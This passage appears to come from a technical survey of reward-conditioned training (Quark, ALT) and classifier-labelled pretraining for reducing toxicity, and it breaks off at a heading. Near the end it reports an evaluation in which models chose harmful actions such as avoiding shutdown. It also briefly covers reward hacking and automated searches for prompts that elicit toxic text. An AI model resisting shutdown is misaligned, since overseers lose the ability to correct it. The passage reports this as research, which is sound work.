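Here v runs over every token that could come next at position t. The policy π takes the control token as input, but the frozen reference model π₀ doesn't.

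This KL term compares the models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas PPO's penalty uses only the token that the policy sampled. It also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference model's tokens, so it penalizes removing words more heavily. If the reference model gives an insult a 10% chance at some position and the policy cuts this to 0.1%, Quark's term is 0.37 nats, compared with 0.10 for the divergence in PPO's direction. Removing the insult entirely would make Quark's term infinite but raise the other divergence only to 0.105. Quark's term therefore works against detoxification, but with Lu and colleagues' β of 0.05, the penalty for the cut to 0.1% is only about 0.02.

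### One round with ten samples

Suppose the first ten samples have rewards, computed as 1 minus toxicity, between 0.15 and 0.97. With K = 5, each group holds two of them. After training on these groups, the program draws ten more samples under token 5 and sorts all twenty. The numbers are invented:

| Control token | Rewards in the first pool | Rewards in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
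| 4 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0.66 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79 |
| 1 (worst) | 0.42, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.42, 0.15 |

The first ten samples have an average reward of 0.75, and the ten new ones average 0.91. The sample with a reward of 0.95 started in the best group and is now in group 4, so samples need a higher reward than before to get the top token.

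A policy gradient makes the sample with a reward of 0.15 less likely, whereas Quark makes it more likely, but only after token 1. This label lets Quark use positive weights throughout. Peng and colleagues trained without labels, so using only positive weights could have made unacceptable sentences more common.

Quark uses only the order of the rewards when it sorts samples, so probabilities and log-odds give the same result. This is an advantage because a classifier ranks texts more reliably than it measures the differences between them. But at the top of the pool, the order depends on tiny differences in reward. In the second pool, a text with a reward of 0.97 counts as best and one with 0.96 doesn't, although readers would probably see no difference between them.

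If the model fitted the groups perfectly, its text under token 5 would have the same distribution as the top fifth of the pool. In the first round the pool comes from the original model, so keeping only a fifth of it gives a divergence from that model of at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats. K therefore partly controls how far the model moves, as β does in penalised reinforcement learning, because more groups make the top one more selective. Later rounds can move the model further because the pool then includes samples drawn under the top token.

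### Control codes, the Decision Transformer and PPO

Lu and colleagues combined three existing ideas. The label in front of the text comes from *CTRL* (2019), which trained a language model on raw text preceded by a control code, so that the model learned the distribution of texts given the code. CTRL's codes have fixed meanings, such as the kind of source to imitate, whereas a Quark token stands for a sample's reward rank in a pool that keeps changing.

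The idea of requesting a reward comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a network to predict the next action from earlier states, earlier actions and the total reward that should follow. At test time, the user requests a high total and the network produces actions that fit it. On Atari games and other tasks, this matched or beat the best methods of its kind for learning from recorded data. Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas Quark keeps generating new samples. Quark's task is also simpler because each text gets a single reward.

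Quark's idea of keeping the trained model close to a reference model comes from the PPO training of Ziegler and colleagues. Quark omits the value network, the clipping range and the controller for β. Sorting serves as a baseline because it ranks each sample's reward relative to the others.

That comparison ignores the prompt, however. Continuations of a nasty prompt tend to fall into the lower groups even when they are good for that prompt, so a control token partly reflects how nasty the prompt was. This may matter little for toxicity, but when Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) applied Quark to summarisation in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, they found it crucial to rank several summaries of the same post against each other.

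### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with Perspective as the reward, 85,000 training prompts and K = 5. Training took 8,000 updates of 128 samples each, 16 rounds of sampling, and about 100 GPU hours in total. Sampling one continuation per prompt in each round would require about 1.4 million requests to Perspective, and they thank the Perspective team for raising their quota.

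They tested Quark on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each, and on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts not used in training. They drew each token from the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability, and computed perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
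|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.590 | 36.20 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.363 | 38.11 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.050 | 91.16 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark and PPO reduce toxicity far more than the other methods and raise perplexity much less. Both lower the diversity of word pairs, measured as the number of distinct pairs relative to text length, from 0.85 to 0.80.

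This table favours Quark and PPO for two reasons. Both were trained directly on Perspective's score, the same score used to evaluate them. Lu and colleagues also copied the other methods' figures from the DExperts paper, which used an older version of Perspective.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the continuations behind those copied figures. Later versions of Perspective generally gave the same text lower scores. DAPT improved relative to the other old methods, whose positions relative to each other barely changed. The choice of Perspective version therefore affects the size of Quark's lead more than whether it leads.

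The gap between Quark and PPO is too small to settle which is better. Lu and colleagues reported no error bars, because they couldn't afford enough repeated runs, and they built the PPO baseline themselves. A later project by some of the same researchers makes the tie clearer. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, froze a large language model and trained a second model, the adapter, to correct it. At each step, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for every token and rescales them. They trained adapters for GPT-2 Large with different algorithms:

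| Training algorithm for the adapter | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 |
| NLPO, a variant of PPO | 0.136 | 0.032 | 12.13 |

This time PPO had slightly lower toxicity and Quark slightly lower perplexity.

The original Quark experiments used only the GPT-2 family, but the adapter experiments also included GPT-3. An adapter that Quark had trained to correct GPT-2 lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) from 0.197 to 0.056. Training the adapter with a small imitation of GPT-3 instead of GPT-2 lowered it further, to 0.028. Both sets of experiments used short continuations, so they do not test Quark on long answers, where an insult can come late or depend on what came before.

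### What human raters found

Lu and colleagues also had people compare continuations from Quark and each baseline, using 100 prompts and three raters per comparison. The table shows the results for RealToxicityPrompts as percentages. In the remaining comparisons, raters preferred neither text.

| Compared with | Quark less toxic | Other less toxic | Quark more fluent | Other more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
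| GPT-2 | 21 | 7 | 26 | 19 |
| PPLM | 20 | 8 | 27 | 17 |
| GeDi | 15 | 6 | 29 | 15 |
| DExperts | 14 | 10 | 26 | 21 |
| DAPT | 12 | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| PPO | 12 | 12 | 28 | 18 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark tied with both PPO and DAPT, with raters judging each method less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the baselines on both sets of prompts. On WritingPrompts, raters favoured Quark over PPO by 15% to 8%. Raters seem, from the paper's description, to have made 100 to 200 comparisons for each pair of methods on each set of prompts. That gives a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, so even the difference on WritingPrompts could be due to chance.

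The tie with DAPT is more surprising, because DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times Quark's. The likely reason is that this metric measures the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 continuations, while the raters saw continuations picked at random. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, a toxicity probability of 0.360 would mean that 1.8% of DAPT's continuations are toxic, against 0.14% for Quark. Among 200 continuations, that is about four toxic texts from DAPT and probably none from Quark, too few to show up in the ratings.

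The toxicity and fluency measures also don't test whether a continuation is true. In one published sample, Quark continues the prompt "The reason why the Muslims were unable to" with text about founding the first city in North Africa, including the explanation that "they did not have the infrastructure to support a city". The continuation contains no insult and reads smoothly, so it does well on both measures whether or not it's true.

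### What happens when parts of Quark are removed

Lu and colleagues varied where new samples came from and which groups the model trained on. These figures are from a validation set, so they differ slightly from the test results:

| Source of new samples | Groups used in training | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with top token (standard Quark) | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
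| Model with random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original GPT-2 | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Model with top token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Model without tokens | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Training on sorted samples from the original GPT-2 lowers expected maximum toxicity from about 0.53 to 0.291. Repeatedly adding new samples generated under the highest-reward token lowers it further, to 0.194. Using random reward tokens instead gives almost none of this further reduction, because most of the new samples are then generated under lower-reward tokens.

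#### Training only on the best group

Training only on the best group gave the lowest toxicity probability, 0.014 against 0.035 for standard Quark, so this would be the best version of Quark if judged by the classifier alone. But its text became odder, with perplexity rising to 21.92, and more repetitive, with the diversity of word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in that group, and the sample counts support this. With 16 rounds, the model makes 500 updates on 64,000 samples between samplings. If the first pool has 85,000 texts, that is less than one pass through the pool but nearly four passes through its best fifth. The overfitted model then generates less varied samples for the next round, which can narrow its output further. Training on all groups interrupts this cycle because most of the examples are still varied text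 of ordinary quality.

The last row of the table is hard to explain. When the model trained only on the best group, expected maximum toxicity was 0.263 without the control token and 0.115 with it. Leaving the token out should change little, because the same token precedes every text and so carries no information. Lu and colleagues take the higher toxicity without the token as evidence that control tokens are useful, but the two runs may have differed in some other way.

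#### Removing the KL term

Removing the KL term had little effect. Toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.031 and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 13.29. Replacing the term with a PPO-style estimate from single tokens gave slightly worse results than removing it, with a toxicity probability of 0.038 and a perplexity of 13.86.

Likelihood training probably explains why the model stayed close to GPT-2 anyway. Unlike an unpenalised policy gradient, it stops changing the model once the model produces the texts in a group as often as they occur there. In Quark, those texts come from GPT-2 and recent fine-tuned versions of it.

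Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that the KL term was important in a close relative of Quark, because the model could otherwise reach low toxicity by writing gibberish. This differs from Quark's result, although they used the same model, β and total number of training examples. Their objective also rewarded unpredictable output, which may have contributed to the problem. But they kept that reward at the same strength for summarisation, where they dropped the KL term without trouble. They think the difference is that the summarisation model had already been fine-tuned on a clearly defined task, while the toxicity model was a raw pretrained one. The case for leaving out the KL term is therefore weakest when detoxifying a raw pretrained model, although the term did little in Quark's own test.

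#### More groups and more sampling

Increasing the number of groups lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse, as one would expect from a more selective top group. Sampling more often, with the number of updates fixed, lowered toxicity and increased diversity.

Toxicity also fell over time under every control token, because the pool filled with text the model had written under the top token. The tokens kept their order, with the bottom one still producing the most toxic text. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the low tokens' vectors before releasing a model. This removes an easy way to request toxic text but leaves the other parameters that produce it.

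### Sentiment and repetition

The same procedure works with other rewards. Lu and colleagues trained models with a sentiment classifier as the reward, then gave them negative prompts and measured the percentage of continuations that were positive. It was 47% for Quark and 43% for PPO, compared with 0% for GPT-2.

Quark was also used to reward the smallest GPT-2 for avoiding repeated phrases, but it did worse than unlikelihood training, an older method that directly lowers the probability of repeated words. Unlikelihood training left 24% of word pairs repeated, compared with 40% for Quark and 19% for both together. On a five-point scale, people rated the text 3.00 with unlikelihood training, 2.77 with Quark and 3.87 with both. Direct training can therefore do better than sampling and sorting when the fault can be written into the training loss. Toxicity is a better fit for Quark because nobody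 can list in advance the words that make a text toxic.

### From reward tokens to words

Abadal Lloret and colleagues' method, ALT, follows Quark closely but replaces the five control tokens with ordinary phrases: "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". A new token starts without meaning, whereas a pretrained model has already seen these words in use. They also rescored the published Quark model with the Perspective version of late 2023:

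| Method | Version of Perspective used for the test | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Early 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | Early 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| Quark, same model | Late 2023 | 0.148 | 0.018 | 12.47 |
| ALT | Late 2023 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 12.31 |

When Quark was rescored, its expected maximum toxicity fell by a quarter, although the model had not changed. The claim that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO is based on a 2023 score for ALT and a 2022 score for PPO. If rescoring lowered PPO's score by the same proportion as Quark's, the reduction would be about 50%. Compared with Quark's new score, ALT's reduction is 45%.

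Even that comparison favours ALT, because it trained on roughly the same version of Perspective that then tested it, while Quark trained on an older one. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) notes that training on a different version of Perspective would have produced a different Quark model, so it reuses the published scores of Quark and PPO while rescoring other methods. A fair test of textual feedback against reward tokens would train both methods on the same version.

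The summarisation experiment avoids this problem, since its reward model didn't change. Both methods trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Quark reached a higher average reward than PPO (3.52 against 3.38) with about a sixth of the training prompts. But GPT-4, as judge, preferred Quark's summaries to PPO's in only 36% of comparisons. ALT had a reward of 3.58 and tied with PPO at 50%. Length may have influenced the judge, because PPO's summaries averaged 68 tokens and Quark's 49. ALT's were even shorter, though, so length can't explain why ALT did better than Quark.

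SteerLM (2023) also conditions a model on ratings. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), one model learns to predict ratings for several qualities of a response and labels a dataset with them, and a second model learns to write responses that match requested ratings. *HelpSteer* applied this to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters as an alternative to RLHF. A weakness of the original version, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), is that nothing in training checks whether a response has the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 therefore samples responses and trains the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for those ratings. Quark addresses the same problem more simply, by scoring the text the model writes under the top token and relabelling any text that falls short.

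Later comparisons of detoxification methods often leave Quark out. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024), for example, didn't test it. On Mistral-7B, the paper measured toxicity of 13.9% with PPO, 7.4% with DPO and about 4.3% with its own method.

#### Written feedback for mathematics

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to reasoning instead of toxicity. It replaced Quark's reward label with a short written review of each answer, such as "correct and clear". A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on its own answers, each preceded by a review from GPT-5-nano. Then, much as in Quark, it repeatedly wrote answers with a favourable review in the prompt, received new reviews for them and trained again.

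Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the repeated stage. Most of the improvement came from sampling again under the desired label, whereas Quark gained more from sorting the original model's samples. GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same reviewer.

The experiment is also direct evidence against the worry that training on bad samples limits how good a model can become. On one of the tests, the model after the first stage got 68.5% right when asked for a fully positive review, up from the original model's 63.8%. It got 17.1% right when asked for a fully negative review, so it had improved while also learning to produce bad answers on request.

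Luo and colleagues also found that the loop could keep shortening the model's answers. When the requested reviews praised concision, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of this praise and trained on those answers. Filtering out the reviews that mentioned length stopped this. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that places ALT and this method in the same family, warns of a related risk, that a model that learns to follow feedback may also follow incorrect feedback.

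## Using classifier scores during pretraining

Quark labels text that a language model has written. Other researchers label the human-written text that a model learns from, in some cases from the start of pretraining. Because the classifier scores this text in advance and never rewards the model's own output, the model can't hack the reward by producing gibberish that happens to get a good score. But the classifier's mistakes on human-written text still go into the labels.

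### Attribute conditioning

Gehman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2020, which they called attribute conditioning. They took about 150,000 random documents from the open replica of GPT-2's training text and put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" control token in front of each. They trained the smallest GPT-2 for three passes over these documents. To generate text, they put the "nontoxic" token before the prompt.

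| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 18.04 |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 18.91 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text (DAPT) | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 18.57 |

Attribute conditioning barely helped, while DAPT, with about as many documents, halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts. Attribute conditioning probably did worse because its "nontoxic" token carried little information. Only 2.1% of documents in this collection score 0.5 or more, so if that was the cut-off, about 98% of the sample had the same label. DAPT, by contrast, used only documents that scored 0.032 or less. Labelling whole documents is also crude, since a long article can contain an insult and still count as non-toxic.

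### Korbak and colleagues' five objectives

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues labelled individual sentences and trained models from scratch. In the toxicity experiments, a sentence's reward R was minus its toxicity score from Detoxify's "unbiased" classifier. They ran the same experiments with two other rewards, one for avoiding personal information and one for following Python's style guide.

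Ordinary pretraining makes every sentence more likely. They compared it with five alternatives:

- Filtering drops each document whose average reward is below a threshold, then repeats the remaining documents until training has used the same number of tokens.
- Conditional training puts a control token for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence and trains on everything in the ordinary way.
- Unlikelihood training treats good sentences in the ordinary way, but for each token of a bad sentence it maximises ln(1 − π(token)), which makes that token less likely.
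- Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's ordinary objective by e^(R/β).
- Advantage-weighted regression uses e^((R − V)/β) instead, where V is a prediction of the sentence's reward that the model learns alongside the text.

Take a document with three sentences: "The council met on Tuesday. Only an idiot would back its plan. Two dogs fought outside." With GOOD and BAD standing for the control tokens, conditional training would turn it into this:

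GOOD The council met on Tuesday. BAD Only an idiot would back its plan. BAD Two dogs fought outside.

The toxicity scores in this table are invented, but the thresholds and β are those of the experiment:

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Filtering | Conditional training | Unlikelihood | Reward-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday. | 0.0004 | Dropped | More likely after GOOD | More likely | Weight 1.00 |
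| Only an idiot would back its plan. | 0.90 | Dropped | More likely after BAD | Less likely | Weight 0.41 |
| Two dogs fought outside. | 0.004 | Dropped | More likely after BAD | Less likely | Weight 1.00 |

The harmless sentence about dogs counts as bad because the threshold for conditional training is extremely strict. Korbak and colleagues list it as 0.00056, which must refer to the toxicity score because their reward is never positive. A sentence is therefore good only if Detoxify gives it less than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic. Detoxify's training labels are too coarse for such fine distinctions, so the GOOD token probably marks very bland sentences rather than merely inoffensive ones.

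The table also shows that reward-weighted regression still trains the model to imitate toxic text. With β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0, even the most toxic sentence gets a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37. Advantage-weighted regression can give toxic sentences even more weight. If the text so far is hostile and the model predicts a reward of −0.8, a sentence with a reward of −0.9 gets a weight of e^(−0.1), or 0.90.

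#### How conditional training works at generation time

To generate text, the program starts with GOOD and blocks both control tokens from then on. Without the block, the model could write BAD and continue from there, because it learned to predict the control tokens as well as the words. Korbak and colleagues also left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text.

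In a doctoral thesis, Korbak explains conditional training with Bayes' rule:

P(text | GOOD) ∝ P(text) × P(GOOD | text)

The threshold makes the last term either 1 or 0 for each sentence, so the target is web text without its bad sentences. Distribution matching with a yes/no filter has a target of the same form. Dropping the bad sentences from the training data would also give this target, but conditional training lets the model learn grammar and facts from sentences it shouldn't imitate.

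### Toxicity, ability and variety

Korbak and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's smallest architecture, 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for a model of this size according to published scaling laws. The training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large open collection of web pages, books, code and other text.

They generated 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, without a prompt, and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Toxicity was still falling at the end of training, so more data might have lowered it further.

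Detoxify supplied both the training labels and the test scores, which favours every method trained on its scores. This bias is probably smaller here than in PPO or Quark, because the models were not rewarded for their own samples and so had little opportunity to learn to produce strange text that Detoxify scores wrongly.

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between GPT-3 and each model on text that GPT-3 had written. Conditional training had the best combination of low toxicity and low divergence of the five methods. They also fine-tuned each model on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark:

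| Pretraining | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |
| None | 53.4 |

The 0.7-point drop from conditional training is about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining.

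Reward-weighted regression scored hardly better on GLUE than no pretraining at all, but its batch size may partly explain this. Both regression methods used batches of 1,024 sequences, while the other methods used 64, so the regression methods made only a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch sizes deliberately, based on training loss, but the difference makes the poor GLUE scores weak evidence against weighting by reward in general.

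Conditional training made the vocabulary of the samples as a whole less varied, but individual samples repeated words about as often as those from ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood and the two regression methods preserved overall variety but made individual samples slightly more repetitive. None of the methods caused the kind of collapse that unpenalised reinforcement learning does.

#### Adversarial prompts

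Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, search for prompts that would lead each model to write toxic text. The search ran for ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far.

For the best prompt the search found, the average toxicity of the responses was 0.96 with ordinary pretraining, 0.16 with conditional training and 0.008 with unlikelihood training. So the GOOD token still had a strong effect when the prompt was abusive, but 0.16 is more than a hundred times the conditionally trained model's average without a prompt. Toxicity kept rising with further rounds for all methods, with no clear sign of levelling off.

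Unlikelihood was robust but had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, perhaps because the strict threshold made it suppress ordinary words in many harmless sentences. Its advantage in robustness didn't extend to the reward for avoiding personal information, where it was the least robust method.

### Scoring from the start or fine-tuning afterwards

Korbak and colleagues argue that using feedback throughout pretraining is better than pretraining normally and correcting the model later. To test this, they took models trained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and trained them on the rest (about 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens, respectively) with each of the five objectives. Conditional training from the start gave lower toxicity than any of these runs, and the gap was larger when the fine-tuning was shorter.

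The paper gives exact figures only for personal information, measured as detected items per character: 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 after the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 after the shorter one. It says that the shorter run used "3.3B" tokens, but that is the size of the whole training set, and the design implies 300 million. It also describes pretraining with feedback as two to three times as effective as the shorter run, although their rates differ by a factor of only 1.8.

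These are large budgets for fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues note that other projects used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget, compared with 10% or 50% here. In that respect, the test was generous to fine-tuning. In other respects it wasn't:

- The models trained with feedback from the start saw two to eleven times as many scored tokens. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of early feedback from the benefit of more feedback.
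- The control tokens were new to the ordinary models. Adding them made the models worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run.
- Fine-tuning used the same fixed web text as pretraining. PPO and Quark train on the model's own new samples, and Quark did much worse when its samples came only from the original GPT-2.

Korbak and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the comparison. They say in a footnote that they tried it, as fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They give no figures or settings, so readers can't tell whether the method failed or needed better tuning. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on a larger GPT-2, PPO with a KL penalty reduced toxicity almost as much as Quark did.

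The experiment is good evidence that, at this size, labelling all the pretraining text works better than labelling only the last part. It doesn't show that pretraining with classifier scores works better than RLHF, the usual way to correct a model after pretraining.

### Labelling only part of the data

Adding control tokens to every sentence may be unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

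Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did something similar at NVIDIA with Perspective's scores in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They divided the training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and labelled some of them in ordinary language, for instance "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more and 90% of those that scored below 0.1. About 65% of all samples had no label, including all those between the two thresholds.

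The experiments used models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on two amounts of data and tested on RealToxicityPrompts. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, toxicity probability was on average 61% lower than with ordinary pretraining. Replacing all toxic samples with non-toxic ones lowered it by only 17%. Most of the gain from labelling disappeared without the label in the prompt. Scores on five standard language tasks stayed about the same.

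This effect is much larger than the one Gehman and colleagues found, although both groups labelled long passages. One difference is that NVIDIA's non-toxic label carried more information, because it covered only clearly harmless text, about a third of the data. NVIDIA's models also saw the labels throughout pretraining.

#### Web addresses as labels

A label can come from a document's source instead of a classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of its source, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters this way for the first 90% of pretraining, then left out the addresses for the last 10%.

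The last stage matters because a model trained only on labeled text comes to depend on the labels. When the addresses stayed in throughout pretraining but were absent from the tests, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. With the last stage, a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average score of ordinary pretraining on ten tasks with 33% less data.

Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. Starting samples with Wikipedia's web address made them several times less toxic than starting with nothing. The address also reduced an ordinary model's toxicity, but by less. Detoxify wasn't used in training, so this result can't come from exploiting its errors.

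However, the test had no prompts, so the model could write something like an encyclopaedia article. The Wikipedia label had made little difference to CTRL on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Removing, rewriting or keeping toxic text

Filtering is simpler than labelling, but it can remove a lot of useful text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering C4, a large collection of web pages, by Perspective score. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, while limits of 0.1 and 0.05 left 57% and 22%. Filtering can also remove text by and about minority groups.

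A classifier can confuse abuse with a discussion of abuse. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces a classifier that sorts web pages into safe, toxic and "topical", meaning pages about a harmful subject that aren't harmful themselves. The classifier found 81% of the toxic pages in its test set, and 88% of the pages it labeled toxic were toxic.

#### Rewriting and tagging

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted a 1.7-billion-parameter model to handle harmful requests safely, a broader goal than avoiding insults. They used a language model to rewrite risky web pages so that they explained the dangers, and to turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. They then had it rewrite those conversations as articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

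The researchers trained the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. They then measured the share of harmful requests it complied with.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
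| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral explanations | 20.0 |

A model trained only on the safest text did slightly worse than one trained on unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

They also scattered a tag for "potentially unsafe content" through unsafe passages, at 5% of the positions. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they had no tag for good text. While the language model writes, it also acts as its own classifier. The program compares several possible continuations and discards the half in which the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next.

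With the tags and this search, the success rate fell to about 8%. When the tags appeared only in later fine-tuning, it was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags must be present from the start. But the 30% model seems to have been pretrained on ordinary data, without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral explanations. Together, these lower the rate to 20.0% even without tags, so the tags and the search may account for only about 12 points of the 22-point difference.

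All the models refused nearly every harmful request before the mathematics fine-tuning, but those with safer pretraining refused more reliably after it.

#### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the pretraining data. They trained models with Olmo-1B's architecture on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They expected models that saw more toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly, making it easier to suppress.

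They then steered the models by shifting internal activations away from the direction associated with toxicity. They also tried DPO. Perspective scored the models' output from 0 to 100. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Lower loss means better predictions of ordinary web text.

| Pretraining data | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
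|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

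Without later treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after weak steering or DPO it was clearly less toxic. At a loss of about 2.85, however, the two models were almost equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

The same paper tested NVIDIA's text labels, which cut toxicity to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The paper's description suggests that these models were trained on clean C4. If so, their training data contained few toxic passages to contrast with the harmless ones, and labelling may need the toxic text that filtering removes.

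### Pretraining for alignment in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using pretraining data to influence much more than toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the data was invented articles, stories and papers about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chose the right action in one version and the wrong action in the other.

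The test asked the models to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often they chose the harmful action, in per cent:

| Pretraining data | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
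| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the acceptable action. The good examples created a strong preference, even on questions they didn't cover. As in Maini and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples worked better than removing bad text.

The difference persisted after identical fine-tuning, including DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan.

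*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues as earlier work on alignment during pretraining, but instead adds first-person reflections to the data to give the model a particular character.

#### A separate channel for control

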